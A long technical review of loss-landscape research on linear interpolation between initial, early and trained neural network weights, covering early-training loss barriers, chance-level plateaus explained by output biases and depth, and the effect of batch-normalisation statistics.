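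Goodfellow and colleagues' line search is so effective because of its direction, but SGD's gradients give little information about that direction. It is known only after training has finished, when the search is no longer needed.

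## What happens on CIFAR-10 when the line starts early in training?

Goodfellow and colleagues started their main lines at the initial weights. In 2020 Frankle repeated their experiment on larger networks, then started the line from checkpoints saved during training. On CIFAR-10, starting 16 iterations into training is enough to make the loss rise on the way to the trained weights.

### The set-up

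Frankle used four networks: a fully connected network for MNIST with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, a VGG-16 and a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. All four used the default settings of *OpenLTH*, his software framework for image-classification experiments. He took checkpoints at iteration 0, at every power of two up to 1,024, and at every thousandth iteration from 2,000 onwards. For each checkpoint θ_t, he measured test loss and test error at 100 evenly spaced points on the line from θ_t to the final weights θ_T, so only the start of the line changes within a run. He repeated everything with three random seeds and plotted the mean and standard deviation.

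The batch size is needed to tell how much training an iteration count represents. Frankle's CIFAR-10 runs of 62,560 iterations are the usual 160 epochs with batches of 128 images. For ResNet-50, *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020) gives batches of 1,024 images and 1,251 iterations per epoch, so 90 epochs take 112,590 iterations, which matches Frankle's total.

### From the initialisation

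On MNIST, Frankle got the same curve as Goodfellow and colleagues, with the loss falling steeply near the initialisation and flattening near the end. But on CIFAR-10, for both VGG-16 and ResNet-20, the loss stays close to its initial value along most of the line and falls only near the trained weights. The error stays at the level of random guessing for just as long. On ImageNet, the plateau appears to cover the whole line when the loss is measured at 100 points.

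These curves nearly have the MLI property, though they are not convex. Frankle describes the loss as "roughly monotonically non-increasing", with slight rises for ResNet-20 near α = 0.6 and ResNet-50 near α = 0.99. Lucas and colleagues also interpolated for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and found no rise. They may have found none because they used training data or recomputed the batch-normalisation statistics, but Frankle's ResNet-20 rise is too small to support much interpretation.

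### Moving the start

The MNIST network's curves stay convex when the line starts from later checkpoints. After iteration 1,000, a little over two epochs into training, the network is so close to its final accuracy that the curve is flat.

In the other three networks a barrier appears early in training and later goes away. Frankle measures its height as the largest increase over the loss at the starting checkpoint.

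| Network | First barrier (iteration) | No barrier after (iteration) | The same in epochs | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 16 | 8,000 | 0.04 to 20 | 0.03% to 13% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 16 | 2,000 | 0.04 to 5 | 0.03% to 3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 256 | 50,000 | 0.2 to 40 | 0.2% to 44% |

By iteration 16, a CIFAR-10 network has seen 2,048 images, about 4% of the training set. The onsets are approximate because Frankle checked only iterations that were powers of two at this stage. The CIFAR-10 barriers could have begun at any point after iteration 8, and the ImageNet barrier at any point after iteration 128. The end of ResNet-20's barrier is also uncertain because there was no checkpoint between iterations 1,024 and 2,000.

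The later onset on ImageNet may be due to learning-rate warm-up. *On the Predictability of Pruning Across Scales* (2020), another project built on OpenLTH, describes a warm-up for ImageNet ResNets in which the learning rate rises steadily from 0 to 0.4 over the first five epochs. If Frankle's ResNet-50 had the same warm-up, its learning rate at iteration 256 was only about 0.016, while the CIFAR-10 networks trained at 0.1 from the first step. The sum of the learning rates over all steps so far roughly measures how much training a network has had. This sum is 1.6 for the CIFAR-10 networks at iteration 16 and, with the warm-up, about 2.1 for ResNet-50 at iteration 256. By this measure, the barriers appear at about the same stage of training, so the sixteenfold gap in iterations is not evidence that the ImageNet landscape is different.

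The learning rate may also help explain why the ImageNet barrier disappears. ResNet-50's rate drops tenfold at epoch 30, and its barrier is gone by about epoch 40. A smaller learning rate lets a network settle, so the drop could have helped, although Frankle had no run without it for comparison. A drop in learning rate can't be the cause on CIFAR-10, where the first one comes at epoch 80, long after both barriers have disappeared.

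These results are for test loss, but SGD minimizes training loss. Between two checkpoints of a single run, one can rise while the other falls. *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018) found this for a VGG trained on CIFAR-10 with warm restarts, a method in which the learning rate falls almost to zero, jumps back up, and falls again. The region between the weights at epoch 70 and those at epoch 150 had a higher training loss than either checkpoint but a lower loss on held-out images, so measuring only held-out loss would have missed the barrier. Frankle's networks were trained without warm restarts, which probably makes such a difference less likely, but his finding that VGG-16's barrier is gone after iteration 8,000 still needs checking on training data.

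### What the network is doing at the time

*The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, 2020) follows a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 through its first 4,000 iterations, during which the barrier appears and disappears. For about the first ten iterations, the gradients are very large, the weights move rapidly away from the initialisation, and many of them change sign. The gradients then shrink to their smallest size at around iteration 200 and climb back to a steady level by iteration 500.

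Accuracy improves quickly throughout this period, reaching 55% after 400 iterations and nearly 80% after 2,000, compared with 91.5% at the end of training. So the barrier first appears just after the initial burst of movement. The network then makes most of its progress while the barrier lies between its current and final weights, so the barrier isn't slowing SGD in any obvious way.

The weights also become more robust to noise between iterations 500 and 2,000, which is about when the barrier disappears. Frankle and colleagues removed most of a ResNet-20's weights, reset the others to their values at an early iteration, added random noise, and trained the network again. With weights from iteration 500, the network did no better than from the original initialisation once the noise reached between half and one standard deviation of the initial weights. With weights from iteration 2,000, it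 was robust to noise of a full standard deviation, and at two standard deviations it still kept some of its advantage over the original initialisation.

### Two readings

Frankle offers two interpretations of the early barriers. One is that SGD "makes poor decisions during the early stage of learning" and so makes optimisation harder than it needs to be. The other is that the line from the initialisation is "in some sense trivial", because an untrained network performs so badly that hardly anything on the line could be worse. A curve without barriers would then be weak evidence of how hard the network is to train.

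The second reading has a simple version that can be checked against the reported results. The argument is an inference from Frankle's description of the curves, and he does not make it in this form. Write L_t for the loss at the starting checkpoint and P_t for the highest loss anywhere further along the line. Frankle's barrier height is then

max(0, P_t − L_t).

A barrier can appear because P_t rises, which would mean that the line now crosses a region of higher loss. It can also appear because L_t falls. In that case the high loss was already there, but it didn't form a barrier because the line started at a loss just as high.

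Suppose the loss in the middle of the line from the initialisation is near 2.30, the value from guessing evenly among ten classes. Moving the start from θ_0 to θ_t shifts the point at α by (1 − α)(θ_t − θ_0), which is only part of the distance SGD has covered. After 16 iterations the shift should be modest, so the loss in the middle of the new line should still be near 2.30. But the network has begun to learn, and once the loss at θ_t drops below 2.30, the plateau becomes a barrier, although the landscape has not changed.

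Some invented numbers show how the height would change:

| Start of the line | L_t | P_t | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0 |
| After a few steps | 2.1 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| After an epoch | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| After several epochs | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |

This fits the early onset, because a network needs very little training to do better than guessing. It also fits MNIST, where the network learns quickly too, but the line has no plateau at chance level to be exposed as the start of the line falls.

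Lucas and colleagues also drew a line to a trained ResNet-20 from fresh random weights unrelated to its training run, and the training loss again fell monotonically. The absence of a barrier therefore can't be a sign that this particular run started in a good place.

### Is the plateau really at 2.30?

The figure of 2.30 is the weakest part of the argument, because an over-confident network at chance accuracy can have a much higher loss. In the guide to OpenLTH, Frankle shows output from a ResNet-20 run on CIFAR-10 in which the untrained network has an accuracy of 10.00% and a test loss of 68.261, about 30 times the loss from giving every class equal probability. This is only one example, but it agrees with his remark that the loss at initialisation is "exceptionally high". If the loss stays close to its initial value along most of the line, the plateau could be well above 2.30.

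Batch normalisation probably explains such a large loss. Before training, the stored means and variances are placeholders of 0 and 1, so at test time the layers don't normalise anything. SGD uses the current batch's statistics instead, so this loss doesn't occur during training. At the usual update rate of 0.1, the placeholders still make up 19% of the stored values after 16 iterations, and 3% after 32. Part of the early drop in L_t may therefore come from the stored statistics becoming more accurate. With statistics recomputed at every point, the barrier might appear at a somewhat different iteration.

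This doesn't affect the reasoning about L_t and P_t, which holds for a plateau at any height. But the barrier won't necessarily appear exactly when the loss passes 2.30.

The same argument is safer with error than with loss, because chance error is 90% however confident the network is. If the middle of the line stays at chance, any checkpoint that beats guessing must have an error barrier of 90% minus the checkpoint's error. For a ResNet-20 at iteration 400, with 45% error, that would be a rise of 45 percentage points. Anyone with a few saved checkpoints could test this prediction. A much smaller rise would show that the plateau had already begun to fall below chance by the end of the first epoch.

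The chance-level argument cannot explain why the barrier disappears. By iteration 2,000, ResNet-20 has an accuracy of nearly 80%, and a network that accurate typically has a loss well below 1. With no barrier, no later point on the line can have a higher loss than the starting point. P_t must therefore have fallen from 2.30 or more to below 1, so the line no longer passes through networks that do no better than guessing. A lower loss at the start of the line cannot produce this change. The weights have moved to a place from which the loss stays low along the whole line to the final weights, and VGG-16 takes about four times as many iterations as ResNet-20 to get there. *Model Merging* restates a related finding that, for copies of a network trained from a shared checkpoint, the outcome is confined to one linearly connected region from early in training.

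The appearance and disappearance of the early barrier therefore need separate explanations. The second reading explains the appearance well, without assuming that SGD made a mistake. The disappearance reflects a real change in the network's position relative to its final weights.

### Does SGD choose badly?

The idea that SGD makes poor early decisions is harder to test, because the line ends at whichever solution SGD reached. A barrier between θ_16 and θ_T shows that the loss rises along the straight line to that one solution. θ_16 may have barrier-free lines to other solutions, but Frankle didn't look for them. The experiment also doesn't include a run with better early decisions, which might have trained faster or ended at a lower loss. Vlaar and Frankle's ResNet-18s trained well when restarted from the top of a barrier, which also counts against the idea that barriers mark regions where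 training is difficult.

Some signs suggest that the start of training differs from the rest. Guille-Escuret and colleagues measured the angle between SGD's steps and the direction to the final weights, and for their ResNet-18 it was stable except in the first epoch. For their ResNet-50, the few steps that pointed away from the final weights came in the first epoch and towards the end of training. Such steps were rare even then, so if SGD's early steps are poor, it is seldom because they lead away from the final weights.

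Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *SGD Converges to Global Minimum in Deep Learning via Star-convex Path*, ran a test that is closer to Frankle's lines. At each iteration they took the slope of the loss in the direction of the final weights and extended it in a straight line all the way there. They then checked whether the extrapolated value was at or below the loss that the final weights actually achieve:

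ℓ(θ_t) + ∇ℓ(θ_t)·(θ_T − θ_t) ≤ ℓ(θ_T).

Here ℓ is the loss on the data used at that iteration, and Zhou and colleagues added up the differences over each epoch. Any convex curve satisfies the condition, because it lies above its tangents. Zhou and colleagues tested a fully connected network and variants of two convolutional designs, AlexNet and Inception. The condition held for all three networks throughout training on MNIST, but only after several epochs on CIFAR-10. They suggest SGD needs this time to enter the basin of attraction of its final minimum.

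This is the same split between MNIST and CIFAR-10 that Frankle found, in networks without batch normalisation, momentum or weight decay, so the split does not depend on those features. But a failure of the condition is weaker evidence than a barrier, because the condition can fail even when the line never goes uphill. For example, on a plateau where the loss is 2.30 and the slope is zero, the extrapolated value is also 2.30, far above a final loss near zero. The condition would also miss a barrier further along the line, because it depends only on the slope at the current weights.

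Zhou and colleagues also found that SGD got closer to its final weights in every epoch on CIFAR-10, including the early ones. As with the cosines, a random walk would do the same on average, so this doesn't prove that SGD's steps were good ones. Overall, the evidence gives little support to the first reading, mainly because nobody has shown that the barrier hinders SGD.

### Lines one step long

Xing, Arpit and colleagues (2018), in *A Walk with SGD*, had already used linear interpolation in the early epochs on CIFAR-10, calculating the loss at ten points between the weights before and after each update. In the main experiments, each update used a batch of 100 images, but they measured the loss on the full training set so that the curve would show the true landscape. They trained a VGG-11 and a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 and a fully connected network on MNIST, using SGD without momentum.

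Xing and colleagues say that an update crosses a barrier if some point between the old and new weights has a higher loss than both. They counted these crossings over whole epochs of 450 updates. The table sets their counts beside what Frankle's results imply for lines to the end of training at the same epoch:

| Epoch | Barriers crossed, VGG-11 | Barriers crossed, ResNet-56 | Barrier to the end, VGG-16 | Barrier to the end, ResNet-20 |
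|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 25 | 5 | 2 | No | No |
| 100 | 13 | 23 | No | No |

The comparison is loose because the networks and training settings differ, but the two measurements change in opposite directions during training. In the first epoch SGD crosses no barriers, although there is one on the straight line from iteration 16 to the final weights. By epoch 100 the line to the final weights has no barrier, while 3% to 5% of individual steps cross one. Most of these late barriers hardly matter, since Xing and colleagues found in a more detailed count over the first 40 epochs of VGG-11 that their heights were much smaller than the loss itself. On MNIST, SGD crossed 0, 3 and 5 barriers in epochs 1, 10 and 25 when training the fully connected network.

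There is no contradiction, because SGD can go around a region of high loss that a straight line passes through, as gradient descent does in Wang and colleagues' circular trough. SGD could be doing the same during a network's first epoch.

Short lines are also a very weak test for barriers. Over a single step the loss is roughly quadratic:

L(α) ≈ L(θ_t) + sα + ½cα²,

where s is the slope at the start of the step and c is the curvature along it. For a point in the middle to be higher than both ends, the loss must first rise and then fall, which requires s > 0 and c < −s. The first condition means that the batch's gradient disagrees with the gradient of the full training loss, so that the step starts uphill. The second means that the loss curves downwards along the step. Early in training most batches agree about which way is down, and the first condition should rarely hold. Later, as the full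 gradient shrinks, the noise from each batch matters more and uphill steps become common. That would explain why the counts go up just as the long lines become clear.

Xing and colleagues' definition also leaves out steps where the loss climbs steadily from the old weights to the new ones, because no point in between is higher than both ends. Such a step would have a barrier on Frankle's measure, because the loss rises above its starting value. Xing and colleagues could therefore count zero barriers even if the training loss rose at some updates.

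### Bouncing between valley walls

Xing and colleagues found that, for most of training, the loss fell and then rose again within a single update, tracing a roughly convex curve. They took this to mean that SGD moves along a valley by bouncing between its walls, above the valley floor. When they used the whole training set for each update, successive gradients soon pointed in almost opposite directions, as they would if the network were jumping back and forth across the same valley. With small batches, the gradients were less opposed and the weights travelled further, reaching a distance of about 1.7 from the initialisation after 40 updates, compared with 1.4 for full-batch training.

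The height of SGD's bounce is the average loss at the two ends of each short line minus the lowest loss on that line. For VGG-11 in the first epoch, the height was 0.0625 with a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.0102 with a rate of 0.05. By epoch 100, it had fallen to 0.0025 and 0.0011, respectively. ResNet-56 showed the same pattern, with first-epoch heights of 0.0380 at a rate of 0.3 and 0.0084 at a rate of 0.15.

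These heights are tiny compared with a loss of 1 or 2, so starting a long line from a valley wall instead of the floor would make little difference to a barrier at chance level. It could affect a very low barrier, and so the exact iteration at which Frankle's barriers appear and disappear.

When Xing and colleagues trained with SGD, the lowest loss on each successive short line went up and down, but it fell smoothly when each update used all the data. They concluded that the valley floor has barriers, and that a large learning rate lets SGD pass over them. The measurement doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the lowest points on two successive lines are separate places in a space of many dimensions, and nobody measured the loss along the line between them. One might be higher than the other only because a noisy step landed further up a valley wall.

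If there were barriers on the valley floor, SGD with a small learning rate should run into them. Xing and colleagues tried smaller learning rates and found that SGD still hardly ever crossed a barrier. They suggest that SGD probably finds other directions in which the loss keeps falling. This is also the most natural explanation for how a ResNet-20 gets from iteration 16 to iteration 2,000 when there is a barrier on the straight line between them.

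### Between one step and the whole run

There seems to be no direct replication of Frankle's CIFAR-10 experiment from 2025 or 2026, and no published set of lines from the initialisation to partly trained checkpoints. Measuring the loss along such lines would take little compute and would show whether the plateau already appears on the line to a network trained for one epoch, or forms only as the weights move further from the initialisation.

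The closest recent work uses lines of intermediate length. *Beyond Perplexity* joins consecutive checkpoints of a language model, and also joins networks trained by different memory-saving methods for the same number of steps. Some of these methods store a large weight matrix as a product of two smaller ones, which must be multiplied before interpolating. Interpolating the smaller matrices instead would give different networks along the line, because averaging the factors of two products doesn't give the average of the products, as in the two-weight example y = w₁w₂x.

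*Beyond Perplexity* treats a flat, low loss curve between two checkpoints as a sign that they share a wide basin, and a sharp peak as a sign that they are in different basins. Frankle's results suggest caution in extending this interpretation to a whole run. Even if there is no barrier on the straight line between each checkpoint and the next, there may be one on the line between the first and the last, because the training path can turn slightly at each step and curve around a region of high loss.

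## Why does the loss stay near chance for most of the line?

Along the line from initialisation, Frankle's CIFAR-10 networks do no better than guessing until they are close to the trained weights. Wang and colleagues gave the first theory that explains this plateau in both loss and error. They attribute it to the fact that a network multiplies its layers of weights together but only adds its final biases, so the product of the weights and the biases grow at very different rates along the line. This has little to do with how hard the network is to train.

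### Signal against bias

Take a network with r layers of weights, ReLU units, and biases only in the output layer. Halving a ReLU unit's input halves its output. If the initial weights are small enough to ignore and the biases start at zero, every weight and bias at the point α is α times its trained value.

An input passes through all r layers of weights and picks up a factor of α at each one. The part of a logit that depends on the input, which Wang and colleagues call the signal, is therefore α^r times its trained value. The bias is added once, at the end, so it is α times its trained value. The logit for class i is

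α^r s_i(x) + α b_i,

where s_i(x) is the trained signal and b_i the trained bias.

Let S be the lead that the trained signal gives the correct class over the class with the largest bias, and let Δ be the gap between the two biases. The network classifies the example correctly only once α^r S exceeds αΔ, which means

α^(r−1) > Δ/S.

If the trained signal is 100 times the bias gap, the crossing comes where α^(r−1) = 0.01. That is at α = 0.22 for 4 layers, 0.60 for 10 and 0.74 for 16. The table shows the signal and the bias gap along the line, with the trained bias gap set to 1:

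| α | Bias gap | Signal, 4 layers | Signal, 10 layers | Signal, 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.00001 | almost 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.010 | 0.00004 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 13 | 0.605 | 0.028 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 41 | 10.7 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Before the crossing, the network assigns every image to the class with the largest bias, so with ten equally common classes its error is 90%. The three trained networks in the table perform equally well, and their plateaus differ only because of their depth.

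Biases in earlier layers matter less. A bias in layer j passes through r − j layers of weights, so its contribution shrinks as α^(r−j+1). Qu and Horvath derived the same rule for merged networks, where averaging shrinks the weights. The last layer's biases contribute most to keeping the error at chance because they shrink most slowly.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Wang and colleagues' Theorem 1 makes this precise. It measures a weight matrix by its spectral norm, the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and assumes the following:

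- The network is fully connected, with at least three layers, ReLU or linear units, and biases only on the output, starting at zero.
- The data contain k equally common classes, and no input vector is longer than 1.
- After training, one class has a larger bias than all the others. Its lead over the runner-up is Δ_min and its lead over the smallest bias is Δ_max.
- The spectral norm of each layer is at most V_max after training and at most δ before it, and δ is smaller than ε^(1/r)/r, 1/r² and (1/2e)^(2/(r−2)), where ε is a tolerance of the reader's choosing.

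Under these assumptions, the error is exactly 1 − 1/k from α = δ/Δ_min up to roughly (Δ_min/2V_max^r)^(1/(r−1)). The loss stays between log k − 2eε and log k + αΔ_max + 2eε for every α up to ε^(1/r)/V_max.

The theorem requires a very small δ, below 0.01 for ten layers. Wang and colleagues' experiments use Kaiming initialisation, a standard recipe that gives a layer of 1,024 units a spectral norm of about 2.8. Even their scaled-down MNIST networks start with a norm of about 1.4. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the networks they tested, and the case for applying it to real networks rests on the experiments. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that VGG-16s on CIFAR-100 have a plateau even with ordinary initial weights.

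The theorem also does not cover the first short stretch of the line, where the biases are so small that the random initial weights may decide the prediction. Predictions there may be far from uniform. *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, 2025) found that an untrained ResNet-50 gave nearly all its probability to one class, almost regardless of the CIFAR-10 image, though placeholder batch-normalisation statistics may have contributed. Such a network still has an error of 90%, but its loss is far above the 2.30 that the theory assumes at the start.

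### Two plateaus with different causes

The loss can plateau without any biases, because a signal near zero gives every class about the same probability even when the logits are in the right order. The error plateaus only if the biases differ. If they were all equal, shrinking the signal would leave the order of the logits unchanged, and the interpolated network would make the same predictions as the trained one.

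Suppose a ten-layer network has a trained signal of 10 and a bias gap of 0.1. The error starts to fall at α = 0.60, as before, but the signal there is only 0.06, too small to lower the loss noticeably. The signal doesn't reach 1 until α = 0.79. Without the biases, the error would be low from the start, but the loss would still be near 2.30 for about three quarters of the line.

### Unequal biases from equal classes

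It isn't obvious why one class should end up with a larger bias when all classes are equally common and all biases start at zero. Wang and colleagues found the reason in the order of learning. When the network follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss in very small steps, the bias of class i changes at a rate of

1 − k p̄_i,

where p̄_i is the average probability that the network gives to class i over the whole dataset. The bias falls if the network predicts the class more often than it occurs, and rises if the network predicts it less often.

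At the start, every class gets a probability of about 1/k, so the biases hardly move. If a ten-class network learns to recognise cats first, it gives "cat" a probability of 1 for every cat and still 0.1 for every other image, an average of 0.19. This is more than the 0.1 of images that are cats, so the cat bias falls. Each of the other classes has an average of 0.09, so their biases rise, each at a ninth of the rate at which the cat bias falls. The bias of each other class falls in the same way when the network learns that class, so the class it learns last is left with the largest bias.

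To prove this, Wang and colleagues used a simplified network whose i-th logit is (w_i·x)^r + b_i, which imitates how the signal and bias scale in an r-layer network. Each class in their dataset has its own direction, at right angles to the others, plus a little noise. They showed that, with a probability of at least 99%, training from small random weights reaches zero error with a definite bias gap.

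Chance differences in the initial weights determine the order in which the network learns the classes. Early in training, the weight for each class grows at a rate proportional to its size raised to the power r − 1, so a small initial difference quickly becomes a large one. With r = 10, a class whose weight starts 10% larger takes less than half as long to learn. The weight for the last class hardly grows, but the network still classifies that class's examples correctly because the class has the largest bias and is the default answer.

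The proof needs inputs with on the order of 1/δ^(2r−2) dimensions, where δ is now the typical size of an initial weight. For δ = 0.1 and r = 10, that is about 10^18, ignoring constants and logarithms. So the proof is best read as showing that the mechanism can work.

On real data, the pattern held in most of the small cases that Wang and colleagues showed, where they trained ten-layer networks on two or three MNIST digits at a time. In one three-digit run, the network learned 2 first, then 3, then 1, and the final biases increased in the same order. The exception was the run with 7, 8 and 9, where the network learned 9 last but 7 ended up with the largest bias. Wang and colleagues suggest this happened because the network gave 9 more probability than 7 on images of 8s, which pushed the bias for 9 down. Similarity between classes can therefore override the order of learning.

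### Changing the biases, the depth and the initial scale

For their main tests, Wang and colleagues trained VGG-16s without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ten-layer fully connected networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They measured training loss and error at 50 points on each line and used three seeds for each setting. In the fully connected networks, they roughly halved each layer's initial weights, which makes the initial output a thousand times smaller.

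| Change | Plateau in error | Plateau in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Train without any biases | Much shorter or absent | Similar |
| Interpolate the biases homogeneously | Much shorter | Unchanged |
| Start from smaller weights | Longer | Longer |
| Add layers | Longer | Longer |

Homogeneous interpolation multiplies the trained biases in layer h by α^h instead of α, so that they shrink as fast as the signal that reaches them. It is the cleanest of the four tests because it uses the same trained network and changes only the interpolated points. The other three require new training runs, which could change the trained networks in other ways. Both tests that alter the biases shorten the plateau in error and barely change the loss curve, as the theory predicts.

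The depth test used fully connected networks of 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers, and VGGs of 11, 13, 16 and 19 layers. The scale test used initial outputs of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 times the usual size. Training succeeded in every setting, so a longer plateau was not a sign of failure.

These results also help explain why Wang and colleagues found a convex curve on MNIST but a long plateau on CIFAR-10. The four-layer MNIST network had ordinary initial weights, while the VGG-16 used on CIFAR-10 started from weights that made its output a thousand times smaller than usual. Part of the difference comes from depth and initial scale, so the choice of dataset may explain less of it than a comparison labeled only by dataset would suggest.

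### Replacing the starting point

If the plateau comes mainly from the trained weights, the choice of random weights at the other end of the line shouldn't matter much. Lucas and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 15 fresh random initialisations, using a fully connected network on MNIST and the ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The loss fell monotonically from the new initialisations when it had done so from the original one, and the new lines had barriers when the original line did. They also trained ten Fashion-MNIST classifiers and found no barriers on the lines from any of the ten initialisations to any of the ten trained networks, but did find barriers between the trained networks.

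Tao, Li and Zhan (2024), in *MLI Formula*, went further and replaced the initialisation with zeros. The point at α is then αθ_T, the trained network with every weight multiplied by α. They tested a four-layer network on MNIST, a VGG-8 on street-number images, a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100. Test error fell monotonically in all four, whether the line started from zeros or from unrelated random weights. It also fell when they set every initial weight to the same constant.

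Starting from zero is close to the case that Wang and colleagues analysed, because their analysis ignores the initial weights and here those weights are zero. In the four-layer MNIST network, the error drops between about α = 0.1 and α = 0.3. By the crossing formula, the signal would have to be between 37 and 1,000 times the bias gap for the drop to occur there, which includes the ratio of 100 in the example above.

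Replacing one random start with another changes little, but starting from weights that already contain useful features can remove the plateau. Vlaar and Frankle trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The loss fell steadily along the line from the ImageNet weights to the final weights, but it plateaued along the line from new random weights to the same final weights.

### A shrunken network plus noise

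Tao and colleagues suggest reading the line backwards, from the trained network to the start. They write each point on it as

αθ_T + (1 − α)ε,

where ε can be the initialisation or any other noise (it is unrelated to the tolerance in Theorem 1). As α falls from 1, the trained network shrinks and the noise grows. They argue that shrinking alone does little harm, because the network is nearly scale-invariant, and that the growing noise makes the error rise.

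In a network without biases or normalisation, multiplying the weights of every layer by α multiplies every logit by α^L, where L is the number of layers. This changes the loss, because the logits move closer together, but not the error, because the largest logit is still the largest.

Biases break this invariance at the second layer. If h is the output of the first layer, the scaled network's second layer computes

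σ(α²Wh + αb),

where σ is the ReLU function. This is not a multiple of σ(Wh + b), because the two terms have different factors. Multiplying the bias by α² restores the balance, and in general the biases of layer h need a factor of α^h. That is Wang and colleagues' homogeneous interpolation, which the two groups reached from opposite directions.

Batch normalisation removes the scale instead. For an input h to the layer,

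(αh − αE[h]) / √(α²Var[h] + η) ≈ (h − E[h]) / √(Var[h] + η),

where E and Var are the mean and variance over the data, and η is the layer's usual tiny constant. The factor α cancels as long as α²Var[h] is much larger than η. It cancels only if the layer uses the mean and variance of the shrunken network.

The claim about noise is empirical. Tao and colleagues drew 100 lines to a trained ResNet-20 from random starts generated by several initialisation methods, and the error fell monotonically on 95 of them. They acknowledge that the claim can't hold for every choice of ε. When they used the negative gradient at the trained weights as the noise, the error rose slightly near the end of the line. They also demonstrate the claim with logistic regression, but that model's loss is convex, so it would fall along any straight line to its minimum.

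Scale invariance is not universal either. RoBERTa, a language model that they trained further to classify news articles, had monotonic error curves but performed poorly when its weights were shrunk. They suspect layer normalisation is the cause, but it seems unlikely to be the whole reason, because layer normalisation also cancels a common factor in its input. Attention may also contribute, since it divides weight among words differently when its scores shrink.

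### How the two theories fit together

The two theories focus on different parts of the line. Wang and colleagues explain what happens to αθ_T in a network without normalisation and predict how the plateau depends on depth, but they assume that the initial weights are too small to matter. Tao and colleagues explain why one random start can replace another, but "noise robustness" is closer to a description than an explanation and doesn't predict where the error will start to fall.

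Wang and colleagues found longer plateaus with smaller initial weights, whereas Tao and colleagues found longer plateaus with larger ones. These results appear to conflict, but the two groups varied the initial scale in different ways. Wang and colleagues trained a new network from each scale. Tao and colleagues kept one trained network and rescaled only the weights at the start of the line, so that their average size ranged from 0.001 to 10 times that of the trained weights.

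A likely explanation is that trained weights are the initial weights plus a change. With an initialization of ordinary size, θ_0 makes up part of θ_T, and the layers keep much of their size all along the line. If the initialization is tiny, almost all of θ_T comes from the change, so the signal shrinks as α^r. Enlarging θ_0 after training has a different effect because it only adds noise.

In a network with batch normalisation, the noise may matter most. The overall scale of the weights cancels, so the loss depends on the size of α times the trained weights relative to (1 − α) times the initial ones. These contributions are equal at α = 0.5 if the two sets of weights are equally large, but only at α = 0.83 if the initial weights are five times as large. Weight decay makes trained weights smaller, so it should lengthen the plateau. This is consistent with Vlaar and Frankle's results for a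 ResNet-18, where the loss fell steadily with weight decay of 0.0001 but stayed on a plateau and then dropped suddenly with 0.0005.

### Why the plateaus of 2020 were so long

In Tao and colleagues' experiments, networks with batch normalisation had shorter plateaus than those without, but Frankle's curves for VGG-16 and ResNet-20 have long plateaus. The difference most likely comes from batch normalisation's stored means and variances, which Tao and colleagues recomputed at each point on the line and Frankle may not have.

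Combining the two theories shows how much this could matter. Take the line from zero, and suppose that one ordinary output layer follows the last batch-normalisation layer. The normalising step removes the factor of α that has built up, and the layer's own trainable scale and shift then multiply its output by α once. The output layer adds one more factor, which makes the logits

α²s_i(x) + αb_i.

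The network behaves as if it had two layers, whatever its real depth. If the signal is 100 times the bias gap, the error starts to fall at α = 0.01. If the statistics are frozen at their trained values, each normalisation layer instead applies a fixed scale and offset, so the factors of α build up with depth again and the long plateau returns.

Tao and colleagues compared three ways of handling the stored batch-norm means and variances in a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100: freezing them, interpolating them between the two ends of the line, or resetting them and recomputing them on training data. The error fell monotonically in every case, but freezing and interpolating gave longer plateaus than recomputing. In Vlaar and Frankle's ResNet-18, interpolating only the stored means and variances in one block of layers, with everything else at its trained value, gave much the same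 curve as interpolating the whole block.

Interpolated statistics could explain why Frankle's ResNet-50 on ImageNet did not improve until the last hundredth of the line. An untrained network stores a placeholder variance of 1. Suppose a channel's true variance after training is 0.01. At α = 0.99, the interpolated variance is about 0.02, twice the true value, so the signal leaves the layer at about 70% of its proper size. After dozens of such layers, very little of the signal would remain, although residual connections would soften the effect.

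Stored statistics cannot explain the plateaus that Lucas and colleagues found after recomputing them, but noise from the initial weights could.

Tao and colleagues' most important result for early training comes from lines they drew from iterations 16, 4,000 and 16,000 to the end of training for the same two networks. When they interpolated the statistics, they found barriers in the test error, as Frankle had, but when they recomputed the statistics, the error fell monotonically on every line.

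This fits the idea that an early barrier is the old plateau becoming visible as the checkpoint's own error falls. It also means that mismatched statistics largely caused the plateau in the middle of those lines. The later disappearance of Frankle's barriers is then weaker evidence that the weights have moved to a better region, because the stored statistics at the two ends also become more alike during training. Tao and colleagues tested only three checkpoints and showed only test error, so a small rise in training loss could remain.

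### When biases make the loss rise

Tao and colleagues also use biases to explain lines on which the loss rises. They trained ResNet-20s on CIFAR-100 with a high learning rate, and also with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, following settings in which Lucas and colleagues had seen MLI fail. Some of these networks had barriers, and their biases were spread more widely around zero than those of networks with monotonic curves. The same was true of VGG-16s trained with Adam on CIFAR-10.

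The logit formula shows how widely spread biases could cause a barrier. While the signal is near zero, the network gives every image the same unequal probabilities. When the classes are equally common, this always gives a higher loss than assigning each class the same probability. Suppose one of ten classes has a bias 1 above the others. If there is still no signal at α = 0.5, the loss there is 2.315, only 0.013 above the 2.303 from equal probabilities. With a bias 5 above the others, the loss is 2.80, a rise of 0.50.

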